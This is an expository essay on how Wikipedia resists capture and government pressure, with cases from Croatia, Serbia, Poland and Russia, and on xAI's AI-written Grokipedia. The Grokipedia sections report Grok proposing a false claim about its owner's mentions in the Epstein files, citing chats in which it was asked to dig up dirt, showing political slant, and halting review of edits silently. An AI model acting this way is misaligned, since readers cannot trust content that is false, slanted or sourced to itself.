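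The article on Jasenovac shows how the group used its power. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run during the Second World War by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a puppet of Nazi Germany. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. A casual reader could have mistaken this for neutrality because the article presented two sides. The rule on due weight forbids this kind of balance, but the people with the power to enforce the rule were protecting the text.

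All of this was publicly known. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, dates the first complaints by editors to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. According to English Wikipedia's article *Croatian Wikipedia*, the daily Jutarnji list put the affair on its front page in September 2013, and two days later the education minister told students to avoid the site. The group kept control of Croatian Wikipedia for seven more years after that.

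Editors from other Wikipedias finally removed the group. *December discussions around the wiki* (Smallbones and Bri, 2019) reports that an editor opened a request for comment in October 2019 on Meta, the site where volunteers from every language discuss common business. In November 2020, a separate request there led to a ban on Kubura, the group's leader, from all Wikimedia sites. One participant said Kubura had an "army of socks", meaning fake accounts. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the ban to the Wikimedia Foundation, but Smallbones attributes it to volunteers. Other administrators also lost their posts.

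The fake accounts played a large part in his downfall because people who knew no Croatian history could prove their use from technical data. Some participants in the ban discussion cared just as much about the whitewashing of war crimes, but a false statement about Jasenovac had never been enough to remove an administrator.

The Foundation then hired an outside expert on disinformation, a native speaker who stayed anonymous. His report, published in June 2021, called the affair "project capture". It recommended that the Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias choose administrators jointly and consider merging, and it warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. The site has improved. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators welcomed an article on minority languages in Croatia, which would have been impossible before. But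 two years after the ban, Croatian Wikipedia still had only a draft policy on when administrators may block someone.

### Why nobody took over Serbian Wikipedia

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022. Five worked mainly on Croatian Wikipedia, four worked mainly on Serbian Wikipedia, and most of the others had roles covering many languages. The researchers used these interviews to identify three conditions that together made capture possible.

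| Condition | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Value as a target | Large national audience | Large national audience |
| Early openness of offices | Depended on personal ties to the ruling group | Administrator after a month of editing, bureaucrat after two |
| Formal organisation | No procedure for removing administrators as late as June 2021 | Written rules for appointing, removing and blocking, and a local association |

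The first condition helps explain why nobody tried to capture the other two Wikipedias in the region. Bosnian has far fewer speakers. The Serbo-Croatian edition, which serves all the national variants, has so few readers that one editor called it invisible to most Croatians. Another described it as a place for outcasts.

The second condition is surprising because making anybody an administrator after a month seems to invite a takeover. In the researchers' account, it worked because the early Serbian editors combined it with rules. Voters in administrator elections, for instance, needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which made it harder to win with fake accounts. By the time a faction might have tried to take over, people who disagreed with one another held the offices. One Serbian editor put the split between liberals and right-wingers at about half and half,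 the sort of mix that Shi and colleagues linked to better-rated articles.

Croatian Wikipedia had neither open offices nor formal rules. The researchers conclude that the risk of capture is highest for a valuable target with closed offices and personal rule, lowest for a project with open offices and formal rules, and in between for a project with only one of these protections.

The evidence for that last step is thin. The Croatian and Serbian sites differed on both protections, so comparing them cannot show whether either protection would have been enough alone. Serbian also has more native speakers than Croatian (7.3 million to 4.9 million), and its Wikipedia averaged 318 active editors a month, compared with 181 on the Croatian site. The takeover caused some of the gap in editors, because hostile administrators drive people out, but some of it probably predates the takeover.

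The interviewees also knew the outcome when they were interviewed. Much of the account of the Serbian Wikipedia's openness comes from one of its founders, who had good reason to remember it fondly. None of the three researchers speaks the language fluently, and the two former Croatian administrators they contacted did not reply. The rule pages are firmer evidence, because anyone can look up their wording on a given date.

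A few other cases fit. In a request for comment that closed in 2019, editors of Azerbaijani Wikipedia described similar abuses: blocks used as a weapon, fake accounts, decisions made on WhatsApp and Facebook, and revisionism about the Armenian genocide. Volunteers have reported similar problems on the Chechen and Hindi editions. But nobody has scored many Wikipedias on the three conditions and checked whether the scores predict capture.

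### The Serbian bans of 2026

On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned six prominent editors of Serbian Wikipedia from all its sites. Three were administrators, and two of those were also bureaucrats. Three more administrators gave up their rights soon afterwards. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) note in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that the Foundation gave no public reasons, but they think its decision probably had to do with complaints of nationalist bias. The Serbian magazine Vreme had reported in 2024 on revisionist Wikipedia articles about the Yugoslav wars, and another magazine, Radar, had reported on pro-government wording in articles about the anti-corruption protests.

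This makes the contrast with Croatia less clear. The 2021 report had already said that Serbian Wikipedia was open to nationalist bias, and Kharazian and colleagues claim only that it had largely avoided capture. An experienced Serbian editor told The Signpost that the six did not seem to be a group and included both supporters and opponents of the government. If so, Serbian Wikipedia may have had biased articles without anyone taking over its positions of authority, and the three conditions would explain little about bias of that kind.

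The number of administrators had fallen, however, and in April 2026 Serbian Wikipedia had about ten active ones for more than 700,000 articles. Appointing administrators freely in the early years does not help much once most of them have stopped doing the work.

### The history of the Holocaust in Poland

English Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators, and no group has taken over its administration as one did on Croatian Wikipedia. A few persistent editors can still strongly influence how it covers a subject that not many others know well.

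In February 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein published *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* in the Journal of Holocaust Research. After studying 25 Wikipedia articles and nearly 300 pages of discussion behind them, they accused a small group of editors of spreading a version of history that Polish nationalists prefer. They said the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how many Poles had rescued Jews, and overstated Jewish support for communism and Jewish collaboration with the Nazis.

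Errors in this field were already known to last for years. For about 15 years, until 2019, Wikipedia's article on the Warsaw concentration camp included the claims that the Germans had murdered some 200,000 people there, mostly non-Jewish Poles, and that they had used gas chambers. Historians do not accept these claims. Few readers of English could check Polish sources, and those who could did not check them.

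The accused editors denied that they had distorted anything or acted as a group. They said the essay had picked a few bad sentences out of many thousands of edits and relied on the account of Icewhiz, an opponent whom Wikipedia had banned for harassment in 2019. Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist who edits as Piotrus and was one of the accused, later argued their case in the academic journal Holocaust Studies. Grabowski was also involved in the wider dispute. He has written for years about Poles who took part in the persecution of Jews, and in 2021 a Polish court ordered him to apologise for a passage in a book he had co-edited. An appeal court later overturned the order.

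The evidence is stronger for the historians' charge of distortion than for their charge of intent. Any specialist can check a sentence about rescuers against the archives and the scholarly literature, and on such points Grabowski and Klein know the subject far better than most editors do. Intent is harder to establish because an edit history records who added a sentence and when, and a sincere believer, a careless reader and a propagandist would all leave the same record. Several people who share a view of their country's past can also produce a slant without agreeing to do so.

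The Arbitration Committee opened a case in March 2023 on its own initiative, which is unusual, and decided it that May. It barred three editors from the topic, two whom the essay had criticised and one from the other side. It also strengthened a 2019 rule on source quality. If an editor removes a source that does not come from a peer-reviewed journal, a scholarly book or a reputable institution, nobody may restore it without getting agreement on the talk page.

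That rule is about as close as the committee comes to deciding content. It cleverly leaves the history to the editors but changes what happens when they deadlock. Text that has stood for years usually survives a deadlock, but under this rule a weak source is removed, and anyone who wants it back must make the case for it. Two years later, in the Israel-Palestine case, the committee would not even restrict the words in article titles.

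The committee could not rule on whether the 25 articles were accurate. Klein objected that the ruling had treated the falsification of history as a question of manners. She had a point, because a courteous editor can mislead readers using only respectable books, by quoting the chapter on rescuers and skipping the one on informers. Only someone who has read both chapters will notice, and the committee's members are elected for their judgement of conduct. Experts could have reviewed the articles and published a list of errors for the editors to act on, without giving anyone the power to dictate the text, but nobody on Wikipedia was responsible for asking them.

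### Congress asks for editors' names

Governments also put pressure on Wikipedia, and American pressure matters most because the Foundation is in San Francisco. In spring 2025, members of Congress from both parties, led by Wasserman Schultz, Bacon and colleagues, wrote to the Foundation to ask how it kept ideologically motivated edits from displacing well-sourced facts. They asked for data on disputes, but their list of questions on accountability included no request for anyone's identity.

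In a second letter, dated 27 August 2025, the Republican chairs of the House Oversight Committee (2025) and one of its subcommittees said they were investigating foreign operations and academics who try to sway American opinion through Wikipedia. They asked for six kinds of record, including identifying details, "such as names, IP addresses, registration dates", for every editor the Arbitration Committee had acted against since January 2023.

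The period covers a wide range of cases, including the three editors barred from the history of Jews in Poland and all eight barred from the Israel-Palestine conflict, two of whom were on the pro-Israel side. It also includes people whose only offence was rudeness, and disputes unrelated to foreign policy.

There is a reasonable case for an inquiry. The letter cites research into pro-Kremlin attempts to plant material in Wikipedia and, through it, in AI chatbots, and a legislature may want to know whether the site can defend itself. Larry Sanger told JNS that there was massive support for such an investigation. But Congress could learn how the Foundation deals with manipulation from the other five requests, and the committee's decisions on editors are mostly public already. Names would add the ability to find the people. *GOP Investigation Pressures Wikipedia to Reveal Identities of Editors*,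 published by the progressive outlet Common Dreams, connects the demand for names to a plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to "identify and target" editors.

The Foundation had until 10 September. JNS's *Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials* reported in late October that the Foundation said it had replied and was in regular contact with the committee, while an aide to one of the two chairs said the Foundation had not yet produced the documents. The letter is a request and, unlike a subpoena, carries no penalty. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome since, and the request will lapse with the present Congress in January 2027 unless the next chair takes it up.

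Pressure also came from outside that committee in October 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz sent his own letter about bias on Wikipedia and its effect on AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia* summarises the letter. Legis1 reports that the Foundation hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby for it in the second quarter of 2026.

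Elsewhere, demands for identities have come through courts and general laws. In India, the news agency ANI sued over its Wikipedia article in 2024, and a Delhi court ordered the Foundation to disclose who had edited the article. The two sides agreed on a way to serve court papers on the editors without making their names public. In Britain, the strictest category of the Online Safety Act would require a site to offer its users identity checks, a poor fit for an encyclopedia written under pseudonyms. The Signpost reported in July 2026 that Wikipedia had escaped that category "for now".

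### Fines, prison and a copy of the encyclopedia

Russia began with fines. In November 2022 a court fined the Foundation two million roubles for refusing to delete what the court called false information from seven articles, on subjects including the killings in Bucha and the destruction of the theatre in Mariupol. Fortune (2023) reported the following April that the Foundation had taken nothing down and was appealing against the fines. Because the Foundation is based in San Francisco, it can resist a Russian court more easily than it can resist Congress.

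A government that cannot act against an encyclopedia's host can still block its own citizens' access. Indonesia blocked the login address for Wikimedia sites for nearly two months in 2026 because the Wikimedia Foundation had put off registering with the authorities. The government threatened to block the sites altogether, and on 25 April the Foundation agreed to register (Bri, Mitchsavl and colleagues, 2026, *Indonesian editors, you shall return!*). Editors in Indonesia can log in again.

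Governments can also go after the editors. Belarusian police arrested Mark Bernstein, one of the most active editors of Russian Wikipedia, in March 2022, after a pro-government channel published his details and accused him of spreading false information about the invasion of Ukraine. He spent 15 days in jail and then received three years of restricted freedom. A court gave another Belarusian, Pavel Pernikau, two years in a penal colony over his edits. Saudi Arabia arrested two volunteer administrators, Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sofiani, in 2020 and imprisoned them. An appeal court raised Khalid's sentence from five years to 32, though later rulings reportedly shortened it.

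The Belarusian volunteers' sentences should have ended by now, but volunteers are still in danger. In July, The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) listed the penal colonies among the site's current threats, and the Wikimedia Foundation is expanding the human rights team that protects volunteers.

A state can also combine imprisonment with capture from inside. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users over what it called infiltration of Chinese Wikipedia. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2021), a Foundation official feared that someone could extort or persecute volunteers who are publicly identifiable and have access to other people's data. Checkusers have such access and ordinary editors don't, so a state that controls a checkuser could learn who wrote an article it dislikes.

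Russia has meanwhile built a replacement called Ruwiki. It started in 2023 under Vladimir Medeyko, who had long led the association of Russian Wikipedia volunteers, and opened fully in January 2024. Ruwiki copied Russian Wikipedia's articles, which the free licence allows, and changed them to comply with Russian law. In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025), Trokhymovych and colleagues compared 1.9 million articles on the two sites and found that the great majority were still plain copies. That probably helps Ruwiki, because a reader who finds its articles on chemistry and football reliable has less reason to doubt the one on Ukraine.

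Officials had talked of blocking the original once Russia had a substitute, but had not done so by 2025, so readers in Russia could still compare the two.

### Which safeguards worked

The outside appeal saved Croatian Wikipedia, but years late. Earlier requests on Meta had failed to fix the problem, a failure the 2021 report called a "significant weakness" in how Wikimedia governs itself. The volunteers on Meta mostly could not read Croatian, and they were reluctant to overrule a site that is supposed to govern itself. Jan Eissfeldt, who headed the Foundation's trust and safety team, told Smallbones that it had not properly understood the risk of splitting one language community into several Wikipedias.

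The Foundation has since acted faster and explained less. After the Serbian bans, Konieczny, whom Grabowski and Klein had accused, asked on The Signpost's page how anyone could discuss the case when "the court gives us no rationale". Others answered that the Croatian report had also come months after the ban. Eight months on, no such report seems to have appeared for Serbia. In November 2026 the Foundation banned an Italian editor. Bri, Beta Beta Beta and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedian governor-elect of Alaska*, understand that he learned of the ban only when he could not log in. Secrecy can protect the people who complained, but it also means that editors have to trust the Foundation on the cases where a government or a faction would most like to influence it.

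Public records did more than any official to expose capture. Journalists and historians could compare the Croatian page on Jasenovac with the English one, and Grabowski and Klein could read years of arguments because nobody had been able to delete them quietly. The one large gap in the records is what editors say to each other on Telegram. The records also depend on editors being able to use pseudonyms. Bernstein's edits were as public as everyone else's, and he was safe until somebody attached his name to them. The House committee's fourth request would link names to edits for every sanctioned editor.

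The Serbian comparison suggests that spreading administrative roles among many people is the best protection against a takeover, but that protection is weakening. Bluerasberry and colleagues counted 411 active administrators on English Wikipedia in April 2026, a record low. That is still far too many for one clique to replace, though only a handful may follow a subject such as wartime Poland.

The last safeguard is the right to copy everything and leave. It worked once, in 2002, when many editors of Spanish Wikipedia feared that the site would carry advertising and moved to a copy of their own. Wikipedia has never run advertisements. Some Croatian dissenters moved to the existing Serbo-Croatian edition, but search engines kept sending Croatian readers to the captured site. Ana could legally publish a copy of the dam article that gives the death toll as 110, but almost nobody would see it.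 Leaving puts pressure on those who stay only if enough writers go at once, though a state with a search engine on its side needs far fewer writers.

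## What happened when an AI company ran the encyclopedia

The free licence that would let Ana publish her own copy of the dam article also helped Elon Musk start an encyclopedia quickly. On 27 October 2025 his company xAI opened Grokipedia, which its chatbot, Grok, writes and edits. The site had about 885,000 articles on the first day, and more than half carried a notice that Grok had adapted the text from Wikipedia.

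Grokipedia is the closest thing so far to a test of an encyclopedia with one owner and an AI editor. But xAI replaced human writers with a model and community control with company control at the same time, so a fault in Grokipedia could come from either change.

### What Musk wanted

Musk promised on X to "purge out the propaganda" in Wikipedia, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* (2025). His argument is close to Larry Sanger's, that if the news organisations Wikipedia's editors accept share a slant, the articles will have it too. An AI editor might also avoid some of Wikipedia's other problems, since it belongs to no faction, doesn't tire of long arguments, and could settle the disputes that volunteer closers leave alone.

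Musk was open about the copying. By his own account, which PolitiFact reviewed in November 2025, his team had Grok go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, correct them and add context.

### How Grok handled a suggested edit

Readers cannot edit a Grokipedia article directly. If Ana found the figure of 41 deaths in its article on the dam, she would log in, highlight the sentence and send a suggestion through a form. The article's public log would list it as "in review" until Grok marked it "approved" or "rejected". An approved suggestion would be marked "implemented" once Grok had added it to the text. In the first months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes, while Ana's request for comment on Wikipedia took about a month.

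The process is fast partly because nobody else takes part. Ben could send Grok an opposing suggestion, but he could not answer hers, and no outsider would read both. In *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Robert Hart of The Verge describes Grok rejecting one suggestion as unnecessary and then accepting a similar one in different words. That is only an anecdote, but it counts against the argument that developers can at least apply one rule to everybody, because rewording a rejected request may be enough to get it accepted.

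The people who sent suggestions also differed somewhat from Wikipedia's editors. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, ranked the pages on each site by the kind of contributor they attract. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18, where 1 would be an exact match, though the data covered only the first weeks of editing.

Grok soon became the main contributor. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it did not favor its own.

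An experienced Wikipedian would have agreed with some of Grok's rulings. Grok proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected its own proposal because a minor quarrel would distract from more notable events. But on 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released a batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article the false claim that the Epstein files had never mentioned him. The files mentioned him several times, though being named in them proves nothing about a person. A model that reviews its own suggestions will tend to overlook the mistakes it made when writing them.

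### Review stops without notice

By the summer of 2026, some suggested edits had been "in review" for more than six weeks. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a routine correction. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public in June, and Grokipedia's article on the company did not mention this. Grok did not respond to the correction, which other readers had already submitted.

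The two researchers then used Grokipedia's search box to collect about 301,000 pages, including the most popular ones. Readers or Grok had suggested a total of 225,496 changes to 34,519 of these pages. No decision on a suggestion was dated after 25 April. On the ChatGPT article, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and ruled on nothing since. In all, 13,002 suggestions were still awaiting a decision. The marketing news site PPC Land, which covered the same data, adds that Grok had approved another 8,658 but never applied them to the articles.

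| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Between 12 January and 5 March | The public feed of edits disappeared |
| 14 March | Articles across the site changed in a mass rewrite |
| 22 March | The last approved suggestions went into articles |
| March to mid-April | Grok stopped suggesting changes, in stages |
| 24–25 April | Grok made its last decisions |
| 5 August | DiResta and Robertson published their findings |
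| September | Updates resumed |

The sample covers about 5% of the site's pages, so the real backlog was probably larger. People kept sending about 216 suggestions a week after April, which would account for only about 3,000 of the 13,002, so roughly three-quarters were probably already waiting when review stopped.

DiResta has a personal grievance against Grokipedia, whose article about her repeated false claims about her former research team. But the evidence doesn't depend on trusting her. Anyone could look up the dates in the logs, and the researchers also compared Internet Archive copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found the text unchanged in every one.

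xAI announced nothing, and it did not reply when The Verge asked, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. The people who lost most were a few very committed contributors. Thirteen of them had sent 42.6% of all the human suggestions, nearly 40,000, and one had sent more than 8,000. One frequent contributor wrote that somebody he took to be on xAI's staff had acknowledged the problem but had no news about it.

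Wikipedia's requests for comment often stall too, but that does not stop anybody from editing. Even if nobody closed these discussions, someone could still add SpaceX's share sale to the article.

### Accepted edits that became rejected ones

The rewrite of 14 March damaged the record of earlier decisions. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted. When the rewrite changed those passages, the software could no longer find them and relabelled many accepted suggestions as "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found".

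In its first week, Grokipedia accepted ten changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. DiResta and Robertson could tell that the log had changed only because the Tow Center had saved a copy of the public feed while it existed. This looks like a software fault, not an attempt to hide anything, but anyone who studied Grokipedia's log as Grabowski and Klein studied Wikipedia's old discussions would get wrong answers.

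By 1 October 2026, Grokipedia was again accepting edits and had launched version 0.3, with a new logo and redesigned home and live-edits pages, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本*, 2026). Nobody seems to have reported what happened to the 13,002 suggestions, or whether the company, now called SpaceXAI, has repaired the log.

During the freeze, AI services could still repeat Grokipedia's errors. A March count by the marketing software company Ahrefs found that AI services had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia. DiResta told Lawfare that in these cases one AI system is deciding that another is a reputable source.

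### The launch articles

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, within three days of the launch. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares them with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. Triedman also works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, but he did this study independently.

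To measure borrowing, researchers split each article into short passages and used a program to score how close in meaning each passage was to the nearest one in the other encyclopedia, with 1 meaning identical. The 56% of articles with the Wikipedia notice averaged 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, though some of those were also copies. For example, the article on an Indian power station had no notice but repeated Wikipedia's text, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". The method detects copying well but slant poorly, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing the score much.

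Grok had rewritten articles on controversial subjects most heavily. Of the 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. For example, Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States begins with the history of partisan newspapers, while Grokipedia's begins by defining the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of the major news organisations. Many conservatives would agree with that claim, but many journalists would dispute it, and Wikipedia's rule would require an editor to attribute it to somebody.

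Grokipedia's articles were also much longer than Wikipedia's. The typical article without the notice was 4.6 times as long, judging by the outlines, and Grokipedia as a whole cited about twice as many sources.

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that Wikipedia's editors grade generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Sources that they grade generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
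| Sources that score 0.6 or more out of 1 in outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first two rows would not persuade Musk, because he objects to that list of grades. The third row is a better answer to him because it uses scores that other researchers had combined from several sets of expert ratings, and it shows a difference in the same direction. However, neither scale covers most of the citations on either site, and Grokipedia did better on academic sources, which made up 19 of its 100 most-cited sites and two of Wikipedia's.

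Grokipedia rarely cited the worst sources, but it did cite the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. It also linked to about 1,050 conversations between X users and Grok. Its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, sourced a claim to a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok did so and said that some of it was speculative. So a user can get the chatbot to make a claim and later find that claim in the encyclopedia with a citation.

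Triedman and Mantzarlis had the impression that Grok gave politicians' controversies more prominence. Their examples were Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, and Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, both on the left. Hadad and colleagues compared the introductions of 395 pairs of articles and found roughly the opposite for American politics, where Grokipedia was more flattering than Wikipedia and put less emphasis on conflict. Both can be true if Grok was generous to politicians in general but harder on some of the left. A larger study found something close to this the following year.

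That study also found that, among the politicians it covered, the average Grokipedia article had shrunk from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. Earlier studies all used version 0.1, so their findings on length no longer hold, and their findings on sources may not either.

### Four AI judges

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, started with people who had served in government in any of 177 countries between 2016 and 2023, and kept the 1,394 who had a long enough article in both encyclopedias and belonged to a party whose ideology political scientists had scored. They downloaded the articles on 26 March 2026, during the slow shutdown. Four AI models then rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 as neutral. The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does.

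On average, the four judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, but they hardly agreed on what counted as bias. Across both encyclopedias, DeepSeek's model classified 86.9% of the articles as neutral, while Anthropic's Claude classified 25% as neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated biased | Wikipedia articles rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 65.3% |
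| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.9% | 10.3% |
| Average | 39.0% | 29.7% |

The averages therefore depend on which models were the judges. Without Claude they would be about 24% and 18%, and without DeepSeek about 47% and 36%. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. These differences make 39% an unreliable estimate of the share of Grokipedia that is biased.

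The ranking of the two encyclopedias is much more reliable than the scores, because every judge put Grokipedia behind Wikipedia, including the model that wrote Grokipedia. Judges can differ widely in how strictly they score and still agree on which encyclopedia is worse.

But the four models' ratings are not independent. Developers train models heavily on Wikipedia, so a model may have learned what neutral prose sounds like partly from it. Vlahos and colleagues worried that their definition of neutrality favoured Wikipedia, so they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. This rules out the wording of the instructions as the cause, but not the models' training. A panel of human readers could rule that out, but the researchers did not use one.

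The judges also saw only the article, so they could notice sneering or flattering language but could not tell whether the writer had left out a corruption trial or given it more space than reliable sources do. Length may matter too, as it did when Greenstein and Zhu compared Wikipedia with Britannica, and the audit did not adjust for it.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia both described politicians more favourably than a neutral text would, Grokipedia more so, but their political leanings differed. In Grokipedia, politicians from parties well to the right on economics (one standard deviation above the average) were rated about 0.22 higher, equivalent to 22 in every 100 judgements moving one step up the scale. The audit found no reliable effect like this in Wikipedia. Politicians from parties that support gay rights were rated slightly higher than others in Wikipedia and slightly lower in Grokipedia.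 Grokipedia also described politicians from parties committed to free elections more favourably, which doesn't fit its common description as simply far-right.

Vlahos and colleagues conclude that a politician's ideology affects their portrayal more in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Their equation explains 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia. The equation also includes a term for each judge, so part of both figures probably reflects Claude's strictness as a judge rather than politics.

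### The writer and the owner

Some of Grokipedia's faults seem to come from the model. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), the founder of PolitiFact, describes looking himself up in the autumn, after updates had resumed. He found two articles about himself, one of which confused him with a baseball coach of the same name. PolitiFact's own review had found additions that no source supported, including a claim that the singer Feist's father died in 2021, which cited an article from 2017. Any owner using the same model would have got errors like these, and a better model should make fewer.

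Adair thinks Grok is good at finding obscure details that Wikipedia lacks, and DiResta and Robertson call many of its articles thorough and well structured. An AI system can evidently write a long, readable article on almost anything, while Wikipedia's volunteers have not written one for most subjects in 25 years.

The halt happened because people at xAI either switched the process off or let it stay broken for months, not because of how well Grok writes. Nobody outside the company could make them explain the halt or restart the process. A company with human writers could do the same, although staff who lose their work tend to tell a newspaper. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

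Single ownership doesn't fully explain the silence, though. Britannica also has one owner, but its editors are accountable for its text, while xAI has not named anyone who is accountable for Grokipedia's.

The cause of the slant is the hardest part to determine. It could come from the text Grok learned from, its later training, or instructions that xAI staff wrote for the encyclopedia. According to CJR, an earlier New York Times analysis found that Musk had adjusted Grok's answers case by case, so it is reasonable to suspect instructions. The difference between articles with and without the Wikipedia notice also made Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI had used different prompts for each group. And when Grok was used as a judge, it rated its own encyclopedia less neutral than Wikipedia, which would be odd if Grok had the same slant by default. But the margin was only about four points,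 and models often find fault with their own writing when asked.

Community Notes on X, another of Musk's companies, also publishes a lot of AI writing about contested subjects, but outsiders decide what readers see. The notes have a much better reputation than the encyclopedia. Approval by outsiders may be only part of the reason, because a note is a sentence or two about one claim, which is far easier to get right than a biography.

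Researchers could test fairly easily whether the slant came from xAI's instructions or from Grok itself, though xAI would first have to publish the instructions. They could give those instructions to a different model, give Grok Wikipedia's policies and source list, and have each write the same few hundred contested articles. If the slant appeared in the other model's articles, it came from the owner's instructions. If it appeared in Grok's, the model would have brought it to any encyclopedia that used it.

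## Which of Wikipedia's mechanisms an AI answer service could copy

Grokipedia still publishes pages, so Ana can point Ben to the sentence that gives 41 deaths. ChatGPT and similar services write each person a new, private answer. Most of Wikipedia's ways of handling disputes depend on a shared public page, which these answers lack.

| Mechanism | What it does on Wikipedia | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
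| One shared text | Gives opponents the same words to argue over | A version that every reader sees |
| Public history | Shows who changed what, when and why | Old versions that nobody can quietly alter |
| A source for each claim | Lets a stranger check a statement | Published sources, and people who look at them |
| Open challenge | Lets anyone object where others can answer | A public place, and people who reply |
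| Reversal | Undoes a bad change in seconds | An earlier version to return to |
| Penalties for accounts | Makes misconduct costly | Lasting accounts whose owners have something to lose |
| The right to copy and leave | Limits what the people in charge can do | A free licence, and enough people who leave together |

### The shared text and its history

A developer could create a shared text for a limited number of subjects, such as a standing passage on each of 500 contested questions, and have the model answer from it, much as the Nordic encyclopedia's chatbot answers only from that encyclopedia's articles. The model would still fit its wording to the question, but people who disagreed would have one passage to argue about. Ana's dam would be among the 500 only if somebody had already complained about it. Wikipedia usually has the article before the dispute starts.

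It would be harder for an AI service to publish a history of its answers, because they belong to private conversations that few people would want made public. Some companies publish their system prompts and the earlier versions of their rules, so outsiders can see how the instructions changed. But answers also change when a developer retrains the model, and if an answer then gives a different death toll, nobody can trace the change to particular parameters among the model's billions.

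Anyone could partly reproduce Wikipedia's public edit history for an AI answer service by asking it the same questions every week, several times each because the answers vary, and publishing the results. Such a log would show that the usual answer about the dam changed from 41 to 110 in March, but not why. Someone other than the developer should keep a copy, since Grokipedia's own log later listed accepted edits as rejected.

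### Sources, challenges and reversal

Citing sources is the easiest of these mechanisms to copy, and services that search the web already link to pages. An answer that comes only from a model's training has no source to cite. Even when an answer links to a page, the page may not support what the answer says. In the interview Kitson reported, Jimmy Wales said that newer models hallucinate less but the problem is still "very, very bad".

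Few readers would notice if a chatbot cited a source that didn't support its answer. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, cites Stanford research in which people clicked through from AI chatbots 0.33% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Google Search. (Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, wrote the essay with Claude's help.) Most Wikipedia readers don't check sources either, but when one person corrects a sentence that its source doesn't support, everyone who reads the article later benefits, whereas someone who catches the same error in a chatbot's answer protects only herself.

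Models could make up for some of this by checking every answer against its sources before the reader sees it. Volunteers don't have time to do that for a whole encyclopedia, so an AI service could do better than Wikipedia here if its developer paid for the computing.

AI answer services mostly lack a way for readers to challenge content in public, as they can on a Wikipedia talk page. A feedback button sends a reader's objection to the company, where other readers cannot see it and nobody has to reply. Grokipedia went further by publishing readers' suggestions and Grok's rulings, but it gave readers nowhere to argue with each other. To copy a talk page, a developer would need a public place for objections and people whose job is to answer them.

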